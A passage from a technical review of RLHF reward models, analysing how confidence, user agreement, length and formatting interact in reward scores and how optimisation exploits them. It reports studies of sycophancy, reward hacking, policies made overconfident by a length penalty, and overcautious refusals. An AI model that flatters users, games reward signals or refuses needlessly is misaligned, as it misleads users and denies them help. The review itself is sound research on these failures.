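loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

Under additive scoring, if high confidence adds d points, the two differences are d and −d. The loss is then lowest at d = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A reward model can get below this only by learning an interaction. The two differences add up to the interaction contrast between confidence and quality, so the loss trains that contrast directly. After fine-tuning, the reward models preferred low confidence on rejected responses, and their preference for high confidence on chosen responses weakened. A chosen response is one that won its comparison, and it may not be correct.

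Their other method leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during RLHF. Let q be the response's score without the confidence statement, m a running average of such scores, and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1. With the setting they used in their main experiments, the formula simplifies to

reward = m + 2s(q − m).

The formula multiplies stated confidence, s, by q, so the two interact. But the reward is linear in s, so a policy does best by stating full confidence when it expects its response to be better than average and no confidence when it doesn't. The formula gives it no incentive to state 60% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

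*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correctness with the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, which does encourage this. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, subtracting the Brier score from c gives

reward = c − (s − c)² = 2sc − s².

Suppose the reward is 2sc − s², where s is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The product 2sc is the interaction. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is 2sp − s², which is highest when s = p. A correct answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.64 at 40%, while a wrong one scores −0.81 and −0.16. The reward therefore ranks the confident answer higher when it is correct and the hedged answer higher when it is wrong, as desired.

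Leng and colleagues' results give mixed evidence that the interaction carried over to the policies they trained. They compared their two methods with ordinary RLHF on six datasets. When the Llama-3 policy answered without reasoning first, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell in all 12 comparisons. But AUC, which measures whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, rose in only seven. An overconfident policy can reduce its calibration error by lowering its confidence in every answer, so the policies may not have learned to vary their confidence with correctness.

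### Agreement with right and wrong users

To test agreement, Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is Sydney" to the user's message. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model then preferred the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
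| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The ideal rates are 0% and 100%. A reward model would achieve both by giving points for correctness and none for agreement, so these rates don't require an interaction, unlike the ranking for hedging.

Because the filter leaves only questions where the correct answer already scores highest, we can test whether a constant bonus for agreement could produce these rates. With a positive bonus, a correct answer suggested by the user must still win, so the rate for correct suggestions must be 100%. A wrong suggestion wins whenever the bonus exceeds the correct answer's lead, so that rate could take any value. A negative bonus could bring the rate for correct suggestions below 100%, but wrong suggestions would then never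 win. No constant bonus can therefore produce both a rate below 100% for correct suggestions and a rate above 0% for wrong ones. The rates for AllenAI's model are very close to what a positive bonus would produce, while DeBERTa's are far from it.

The exact version of the constant bonus therefore fails, but this doesn't show that the bonus depends on correctness, because adding a sentence to the prompt can also shift the scores irregularly. Suppose that, with the sentence added, the correct answer's lead before any bonus follows a normal distribution across questions. An average lead of 0.87 standard deviations and a constant bonus of 0.37 then reproduce both of Skywork-Llama-8B's rates. With two adjustable numbers, this explanation can match any pair of rates, so the rates alone can't test it.

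The usual interaction contrast doesn't work here either. An answer that is correct and agrees with the user has a different prompt from one that is correct and disagrees. The contrast would add two scores from one prompt and subtract two from another, so each prompt's undetermined constant would remain in the result. A better test uses the correct answer's lead over one wrong answer under three prompts:

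interaction = lead (user suggests correct answer) + lead (user suggests wrong answer) − 2 × lead (no suggestion).

For example, suppose the lead is 2.0 with no suggestion. A constant bonus of 0.5 makes it 2.5 when the user is right and 1.5 when the user is wrong, so the interaction is zero. If the bonus applied only when the user was right, the leads would be 2.5 and 2.0, and the interaction would be 0.5. This assumes that the suggestion affects the lead only through agreement, so an investigator would need to average over many questions and wordings. Fein and colleagues used all three prompts, but they report how often each answer won, not the leads.

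### What removing the agreement direction did

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove agreement from the last activation, with poor results. The table shows how often the models preferred the suggested answer before and after removal, averaged over the four benchmarks. Unlike the previous table, the last column covers questions the model got wrong on its own, where a correct suggestion could help it.

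| Reward model | Wrong suggestion, model right on its own | Correct suggestion, model wrong on its own |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

In all five models, the benefit from correct suggestions fell by more than resistance to wrong ones rose. AllenAI's model lost most of that benefit and still accepted half of the wrong suggestions. The direction evidently overlaps with something useful, perhaps the suggestion's value as evidence when the model doesn't know the answer.

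Deleting a flat agreement bonus would also have both effects, so this kind of overlap isn't evidence of an interaction. If a reward model stored agreement with users who are right separately from agreement with users who are wrong, a developer might be able to remove one and keep the other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic and genuine agreement separately and argues that sycophancy in language models is not a single behaviour, but it doesn't study reward models.

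*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which also studied language models, gives a reason to doubt that the bonus for agreement is fixed. The models adopted a suggested wrong answer more often when its source was described as more accurate. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. The study attributes this to models treating the user's opinion as evidence but giving it too much weight. If reward models do the same, the agreement bonus should depend on how reliable the user appears, which would be an interaction with the prompt even if correctness had no effect.

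In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as an interaction between agreement and the user's error. They score agreement from 0 to 1, regardless of whether the user is right, and multiply that score by an indicator for whether the user's position is false. They prove that, under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if agreeing with false positions earns a higher average reward than correcting them. Under additive scoring, this happens when the bonus for agreement exceeds the points for correctness. A developer could prevent it by reducing the bonus for all agreement, but penalising only sycophancy requires the reward for agreement to depend on whether the user is wrong.

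### Whether human preferences contain the interaction

A reward model might learn that distinction if its training data contained it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in three human preference datasets. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the response that agreed more with the claim, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

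| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On moral and interpersonal questions, raters in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment favoured agreement less when the user's claim was invalid than when it was contested. Community Alignment raters favoured agreement with contested claims but disfavoured it with invalid ones, as a developer would want, though the difference is small. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement slightly more when the claim was invalid. These are correlations, and the more agreeable responses may have differed in other ways, such as tone or length.

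The effect of a claim's validity on the value of agreeing with it therefore varies across datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when most claims in a dataset are valid, there can be good reasons to prefer responses that agree, but a reward model can still learn a general link between agreement and reward. A model trained on such data would have few examples to learn the exception for users who are wrong.

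## How the effects of length and formatting vary

The effect of length on a reward model's score depends on the prompt, so no single bonus describes it. It is less clear whether the effect also depends on correctness, because the most direct experiment tested only three of the four versions needed. Most of the evidence in this section comes from reward models, but one study uses a language model judge and another uses human votes.

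### The early link between length and reward

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model on each of three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with machine-generated preferences. They generated eight responses to each prompt and correlated length with score within each set of eight, so differences between prompts did not affect the correlations. They then discarded pairs until the chosen response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount, and retrained the models on the remaining pairs.

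| Dataset | Raters chose the longer response | Correlation, before → after balancing | Accuracy, before → after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70.0% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80.0% → 73.1% |

The WebGPT data had the weakest preference for length but produced the strongest correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the models were confident mainly on pairs where raters had preferred the longer response. Most of the models' confident mistakes came from favouring the longer response when raters had chosen the shorter one.

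Longer responses tended to score higher on at least 72% of the WebGPT prompts, because the correlation averaged 0.72 and can't exceed 1 on any prompt. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the length bonus, which could have been several times larger on some prompts than on others.

RLHF with these reward models mostly made responses longer. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length, only 2% of the gain in score remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons by language model judges, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model.

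Balancing reduced accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points, perhaps partly because it left less training data. Singhal and colleagues had better results when they added pairs in which a rejected response was preferred to a good response written for a different prompt, which teaches the model that relevance matters. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy.

### Concise and verbose answers to mathematics problems

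In their length probe, Fein and colleagues varied length while holding correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem in GSM8K, they took a correct and a wrong solution of similar length, then had a language model rewrite the correct one to be two to three times as long. The table shows how often each version of the correct solution scored higher than the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Change (points) |
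|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, did not distinguish correct from wrong solutions of similar length, but it usually scored the correct solution higher when that solution was longer. The four newer models penalised the longer version. Fein and colleagues attribute this penalty to developers overcorrecting for the preference for length when they curated the training data.

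The experiment has no verbose wrong solution, so it can't show whether the effect of length depends on correctness. Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to the concise correct solution, 1.2 to the verbose correct one and 0.5 to the concise wrong one. If verbosity always lowers the score by 0.8 points, a verbose wrong solution would score −0.3. If verbosity doesn't affect the scores of wrong solutions, the verbose wrong solution would score 0.5, and the interaction contrast would be −0.8. The accuracies in the table would be the same in both cases. The missing version also matters in practice, because a developer wants to know whether a long wrong answer can outscore a short correct one.

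The effect of length appears to vary with the prompt. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised verbosity in mathematics, but its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) on the mixed prompts of RewardBench 2. That correlation could also arise because the better responses were longer or, since it pools responses to different prompts, because some prompts have both longer responses and higher scores.

Fein and colleagues also looked at best-of-64 selection, where only differences within a prompt matter. The correlation between length and score within a prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models for general instructions and 0.08 for mathematics, far below the 2023 figures. Removing the length direction from the last activation reduced these to 0.04 and 0.01. On general instructions, this method also did better than an earlier correction fitted to responses pooled across prompts.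 However, Fein and colleagues built a new length probe for those instructions instead of reusing the one from mathematics, because the choice of probe data affected the result.

### A curved bonus

Simple corrections subtract a fixed number of points per word. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let the bonus follow a curve. They train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone:

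predicted score = f(length).

Finally, they continue training the reward model on preferences while penalising any correlation between its scores and f(length). They train the two networks alternately, so the curve adjusts as the reward model changes. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line for short responses and more slowly for medium ones. For long responses, the scores varied widely and had little relation to length.

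The function f depends only on length, so its curvature is compatible with additive scoring. The scatter among long responses, however, could indicate an interaction. If 100 words add 0.2 points on some prompts and 0.8 on others, the gap between them is 0.6 points for a 100-word response and 3 points for a 500-word one. That growing gap would appear as noise around a curve based on length alone. A shortage of long responses in the data could also produce the scatter.

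Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ODIN, a design from 2024. ODIN gives a reward model two output layers, one for length and one for quality, and trains the quality score to have no linear correlation with length. After training, developers discard the length layer. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out human preferences.

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
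|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| Curved correction | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

The curved correction raised accuracy by 8.7 points on pairs where the rejected response was longer and lowered it by 8.8 points on pairs where the chosen response was longer. Removing the same bonus for length from every response would have this effect. Overall accuracy fell because the chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs and shorter in 40%.

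### Length as a carrier of information

Longer responses may score higher because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that the quality of a response, as a judge sees it, is

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy, and tends to grow with length. The evidence comes from GPT-4 as a judge, not from reward models.

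The formula adds desirability and information mass, but the experiments don't test whether adding them is right. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues kept information mass roughly constant and made responses biased, illogical, inconsistent or toxic, which lowered their win rates. In the other, they asked for concise or detailed responses without changing desirability, and the detailed ones won more often. Both results would also be expected if quality were desirability multiplied by information mass. Distinguishing the two formulas would require changing both parts at once, for example to see whether extra detail helps a biased response as much as a sound one. Even then, the answer would depend on the scale used to measure quality, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Hu and colleagues say that information mass raises the win rate when desirability doesn't interfere, which sounds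 more like an interaction than a sum.

Their experiments show that the effect of length depends on what the extra words contain. Pasting the same response three times lowered its win rate below 50%, while extra words that added detail raised the win rate. Length therefore interacts with content, even if desirability and information mass are additive. A fixed deduction per word would penalise useful detail as heavily as repetition.

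### A bonus that depends on the prompt

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build an interaction between length and the prompt into the reward model:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(x) × l(x, y).

Here q is a quality score, l is a length score, and g is a weight that, like ArmoRM's gate, depends only on the prompt. The two scores therefore add on any one prompt. Training pushes the correlation between q and length towards zero and the correlation between l and length upwards.

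They compared this adaptive model with a standard reward model, with length-balanced data and with ODIN, using human preferences from WebGPT.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, "length-neutral" pairs | Errors, "length-sensitive" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
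| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The two methods that treat length uniformly lost 3.2 and 4.3 points of accuracy, while the adaptive model gained 1.0. Bu and colleagues say the losses occurred because some questions call for long answers and others for short ones.

The last two columns support this explanation less than they seem to, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by what each question needed. A reward model that gave the same bonus for length on every question would also do well where raters had chosen the longer response and badly elsewhere. Overall accuracy is the fairer test, and by that measure the adaptive model is only slightly better than the standard one. The standard model could have learned the same interaction by itself, since nothing in its training prevents this.

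Bu and colleagues tested the prompt's effect more directly in a second experiment, using questions about academia, cooking, baking and law. They lengthened the chosen response and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed between the two. In the adaptive model, the change was larger on topics where human ratings correlated more strongly with length. ODIN's dependence on length was weaker than the standard model's and followed the human pattern less closely. These results are suggestive at best, because they cover only four topics.

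The difference carried over to RLHF. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the adaptive model in 37% of comparisons and the one trained with the standard model in 28%, with the rest tied. ODIN's policy won 28% of its comparisons and lost 31%. Its losses were concentrated in the length-sensitive group, where it won 26% and lost 40%.

### Human preferences for length, tables and emoji

Human votes provide better evidence that the value of length depends on the prompt. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 115,396 comparisons from Arena. Its regression included a language model's grade of each response's accuracy, from 0 to 10, and 13 features of the response, such as length, lists, tables and hedging.

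To let preferences vary with the prompt, they summarised each prompt in three scores, chosen to predict how winning responses differ from losing ones. On an average prompt, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one beats it 60% of the time. This rises to 66% if the prompt's second score is one standard deviation above average, and the same estimates imply that it falls to 53% if that score is one standard deviation below average.

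The table compares variation across prompts with variation across users, in log-odds. The figures for prompts combine the three published interactions, assuming the three scores are uncorrelated.

| Feature | Average effect | Standard deviation across prompts | Standard deviation across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (one standard deviation) | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Contains a table | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
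| Contains emoji | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The value of length varies about as much between prompts as between people. The value of tables and emoji varies mostly between people. 42% of users prefer a response without a table, and 46% dislike emoji. A standard reward model receives no information about the user, so it could learn how the value of length varies with the prompt, but it would have to average over most of the differences in how users value emoji.

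The effect of accuracy also varies, so how much accuracy voters will give up for length depends heavily on what they asked. The first prompt score is high for prompts whose winning answers are long and heavily formatted. On an average prompt, one standard deviation of length is worth 0.39, and the step from an accuracy grade of 7 to a perfect 10 is worth 0.29. When the score is one standard deviation above average, length is worth 0.55 and the same step in accuracy only 0.17. When it is one standard deviation below, length is worth 0.23 and the accuracy step 0.50.

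For a given user and prompt, however, the regression adds the effects of length and accuracy without a product term, so it can't show whether voters value length more in accurate responses. As with Arena's own style terms, the length effect may also include the value of useful detail.

### Which prompts change when the length preference shrinks

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reduced a reward model's preference for length and formatting by retraining it, then measured the result separately for five kinds of prompt. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark with three versions of each correct and wrong response: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The correct response has the longer or more formatted style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong response in Normal comparisons, and the shorter or less formatted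 style in Hard comparisons.

They started with a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained on 74,508 preference pairs. For each pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the model's errors on the three kinds of comparison. They then chose weights intended to worsen Easy accuracy and improve Hard accuracy, and retrained the model. The table gives accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs.

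| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

After retraining, style made almost no difference to accuracy on chat prompts, but on code the gap between Easy and Hard was still 44 points. On harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, the preference for length and formatting reversed. A flat bonus for length and formatting would be the same for every prompt, so it can't explain these differences. A curved bonus could explain some of the variation if responses to code prompts have different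 lengths, and the rewriting may also have removed more useful content from code than from chat. But all three results would be hard to explain without an interaction with the prompt.

The largest loss was on the alarming but harmless requests, where the correct response is a real answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually short. Reducing the preference for length also weakened the preference for full answers over unnecessary refusals, which the model had learned from the original pairs. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. The new weights had reduced these pairs to an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and length accounted for about 60% of that reduction. Restoring their weights to 1 and retraining shrank the loss in Easy accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3,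 without reducing the overall gain on Hard comparisons.

A second version set separate targets for each kind of prompt. With this version, easy accuracy on the alarming requests fell by only 1.7 points. But overall hard accuracy rose less than with the first version (10.2 points instead of 14.2), and the RewardBench 2 score fell more (4.3 points instead of 1.4).

Wang and colleagues also tried weights based only on the difference in length, with the same overall spread. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0% but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, so the model now favoured short responses. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points. They didn't tune the strength of this correction, so a milder one might have done better. Formatting seems to have played a small part in the original weights, which had almost no correlation with lists or headings among pairs of nearly equal length.

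RM-Bench includes the long wrong responses that the GSM8K experiment lacked, so its scores could show whether length interacts with correctness. The interaction is the correct response's score lead over the wrong one when both are detailed, minus its lead when both are short. The published Normal accuracy averages over the styles, so it doesn't show this difference. Comparing Easy with Hard doesn't show it either, because their average leads add up to twice the average Normal lead whether or not there is an interaction.

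### What subtracting a fixed length term leaves behind

Subtracting a function of length alone, whether linear or curved, doesn't change any interaction contrast, because the contrast of an additive term is zero. It can change only the average effect of length. Suppose doubling a response's length adds 0.8 points on prompts that call for detail and nothing on other prompts, and the two kinds are equally common. Subtracting the average effect, 0.4 points, leaves a bonus of 0.4 on prompts that call for detail and creates a penalty of 0.4 on the others. In the votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, subtracting the average length effect would leave a bonus of 0.26 on prompts one standard deviation above average on the second score and a penalty of 0.26 on prompts one standard deviation below.

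ODIN is more flexible than a fixed deduction because its length layer also takes the prompt as input. But it penalizes the correlation between quality score and length across a whole batch of prompts, so the penalty can be zero even when the quality score rises with length on half of the prompts and falls equally with length on the other half. The curved correction has the same problem. Applying the penalty within each prompt would fix this, but would also remove the length bonus where users want detail. Bu and colleagues' prompt-dependent weight is meant to keep that bonus.

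The right size of a fixed correction also depends on the reward model. The 2023 models scored longer responses higher on most prompts, so subtracting the average length bonus would have removed much of the bias. The same deduction would make the newer models in Fein and colleagues' experiment worse at judging mathematics, because those models already penalise verbose correct solutions.

If only correct answers earned a length bonus, as in the Arena example, a fixed correction would remove only part of that bonus and would penalise long wrong answers. Auditors who checked only the average effect could then conclude that length does not affect the model's scores.

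## How optimisation exploits interactions

RLHF can make a rare combination of features common if the reward model scores the combination higher than the sum of the features' separate effects. On a single prompt, the size of this increase follows from a formula for the policy that RLHF converges to. But reward hacking doesn't require an interaction. In this section's main experiment, a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate, which an additive score could explain. All but one of the training and selection experiments here use reward models, and the exception uses a formula based only on length. The small worked examples use invented numbers.

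### The policy that RLHF converges to

RLHF maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For each prompt, exactly one policy does this:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026) includes a short proof. Add a multiplier μ to enforce the sum, differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of one response, and set the result to zero:

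r − β(log(π / π_ref) + 1) + μ = 0.

Rearranging gives log(π / π_ref) = r/β + a constant, which is the formula above. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived related results in 2005 and 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered them.

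If one response scores d points more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by exp(d/β). With β = 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies that relative probability by 7.4.

Real training only approximates this policy. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the common algorithms optimise substitutes for the exact objective. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps.

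### How an interaction changes the mix of responses

Take two yes-or-no features, A and B, and suppose the score is

r = a·A + b·B + c·A·B.

The interaction contrast is c. To see what training does to the combination, use the odds ratio:

odds ratio = p(both) × p(neither) / (p(A only) × p(B only)).

It is 1 if the features occur independently and above 1 if they tend to occur together. Putting the optimal policy into this expression and taking logarithms gives

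log odds ratio after training = log odds ratio before + [r(both) − r(A only) − r(B only) + r(neither)] / β.

Z(x), a and b cancel, so training shifts the log odds ratio by c/β. Under additive scoring, training can make both features more common, but it leaves their odds ratio unchanged.

Suppose all four combinations are equally likely at first, a and b are both 0.2, c is 1 and β is 0.5.

| Features | Before training | After training, c = 1 | After training, c = 0 |
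|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| A only | 25% | 7.3% | 24.0% |
| B only | 25% | 7.3% | 24.0% |
| Both | 25% | 80.5% | 35.8% |

Adding A to responses without B would raise the score by 0.2 points, as would adding B to responses without A. Each increase is enough to win only 55% of comparisons. If half of the responses in the audit set already had the other feature, each test would instead give an average effect of 0.7 points. An additive forecast based on this larger effect would still be too low, predicting that 64% of responses would have both features.

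The change can be larger when the combination starts out rare. Suppose each feature appears independently in 5% of responses, so 0.25% have both. With β = 0.5, training raises that share to 3.8%, compared with 0.5% if c were zero. With β = 0.1, training raises it to 99.9%, compared with 8% if c were zero. An audit set of a few hundred responses from the reference policy might contain no examples of the combination, even though almost every response from the policy trained with β = 0.1 would have it.

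Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training with these resets have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. The shift in the log odds ratio becomes kc/β, so a second round in the first example would raise the share with both features from 80% to 98%. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β were equivalent in the reward model's score, but resets achieved a higher true reward.

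### When scores vary within a combination

The derivation assumes that all responses with the same combination of the two features get the same score, but real scores also depend on the rest of the response. The general result therefore replaces exp(r/β) for each combination with its average over the reference policy's responses in that combination. If the rest of the score has the same distribution in all four combinations, it cancels and the shift is still c/β.

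If it doesn't, the shift can be misleading. When scores within each combination are normally distributed,

shift = (contrast of the average scores) / β + (contrast of the variances) / 2β².

Suppose the average scores are additive, but the standard deviation is 1 for responses with both features and 0.5 for the rest. The interaction contrast of the variances is then 0.75. With β = 0.5, this raises the log odds ratio by 1.5, as much as an interaction of 0.75 points in the average scores would. Training favours the combination because its best responses score unusually well, even though its average score shows no interaction.

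The result also holds only within a prompt. Suppose A and B each add a point on the same half of the prompts and nothing on the rest, without interacting. If all combinations of A and B start out equally likely, the log odds ratio stays at zero on every prompt. Pooling the trained policy's responses across prompts gives a log odds ratio of 0.77, because the prompts that reward A also reward B.

Many developers divide the scores by their standard deviation during training. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, this multiplies the effective β by that standard deviation. The effect of a contrast then depends on its size in standard deviations of the current policy's scores, which changes as training proceeds.

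### Why best-of-N behaves differently

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores. In the first example, responses with both features rank highest whether c is 1 or 0. In either case, best-of-4 with ties broken at random returns a response with both features 68% of the time, and the log odds ratio falls by 2.2. A change in the odds ratio therefore can't be used to test for an interaction under best-of-N. An interaction affects selection if it changes the order. With c = −1, responses with both features would rank last, and best-of-4 would return one only 0.4% of the time.

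When scores vary within a combination, the size of c matters again because the variation is less likely to overturn a larger lead. If the standard deviation is 1 in every combination, best-of-2 returns a response with both features 37% of the time when c = 1 and 28% when c = 0.

Softmax selection, a variant of best-of-N, connects it to RLHF. It picks one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Lamparth and colleagues note that its output distribution converges to the RLHF optimum as N grows. Ordinary best-of-N is the limit as β approaches zero.

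### Reward hacking without an interaction

An additive bonus for a single feature is enough for reward hacking, even without interactions. If a reward model adds d points for an unwanted feature, training multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(d/β). With a bonus of 1.4 points, a feature found in 1% of the reference policy's responses rises to 14% when β = 0.5 and 92% when β = 0.2.

In most documented cases, policies appear to exploit features that each raise the reward separately. When Singhal and colleagues replaced their reward model with a formula that scored only length, the trained policy did nearly as well in the judges' comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an audit of a Skywork reward model, in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy rewrote responses to add one attribute at a time without changing the length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a language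 model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. A policy could earn a separate bonus for each of these.

Separate bonuses also add up, so long, flattering answers full of bold text may receive three independent bonuses. In the first example, the share of responses with both features rose from 25% to 36% without any interaction. If a trained policy combines several unwanted features, that is therefore weak evidence about how the reward model combines them.

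This argument is right that interactions aren't necessary, but they still matter for predicting what training will do. Testing one feature at a time can reveal an additive bonus but may miss most of a bonus that depends on a second feature.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Interactions might also matter when a developer tries to fix a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues call it "bias substitution" when a correction reduces one unwanted feature but shifts the policy's reliance onto another. They demonstrated it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RLHF algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

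The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the score:

reward = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

They did 12 runs of 600 steps with β = 0.02, using four random seeds for each penalty of λ = 0, 4 and 8. They tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where the policy had to write its own answer and state its confidence.

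| Measure | Before RLHF | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The AUC measures how well stated confidence separates correct from wrong answers. RLHF without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. With λ = 8, the changes in all four TriviaQA measures were statistically significant. With λ = 4, they were at or near the threshold for significance. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answer when the user pushed back, showed no clear trend.

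Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while confidence rose by 4. The drop in accuracy also seems to have varied widely between seeds, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that reward models use confidence as a sign of quality, and that a length penalty discourages the hedging that would otherwise express doubt. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the policy's reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. They measured confidence by prompting the policy for a probability on TriviaQA questions, but the reward model had scored ordinary answers to UltraFeedback prompts, so the policy may never have been rewarded for stating a high probability.

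Lamparth and colleagues report a second case, with a different side effect, in which Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three larger policies with another reward model. The policies' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues attributed the remaining reward hacking to overcautious refusals, but they gave only examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

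### How an additive score could produce the same result

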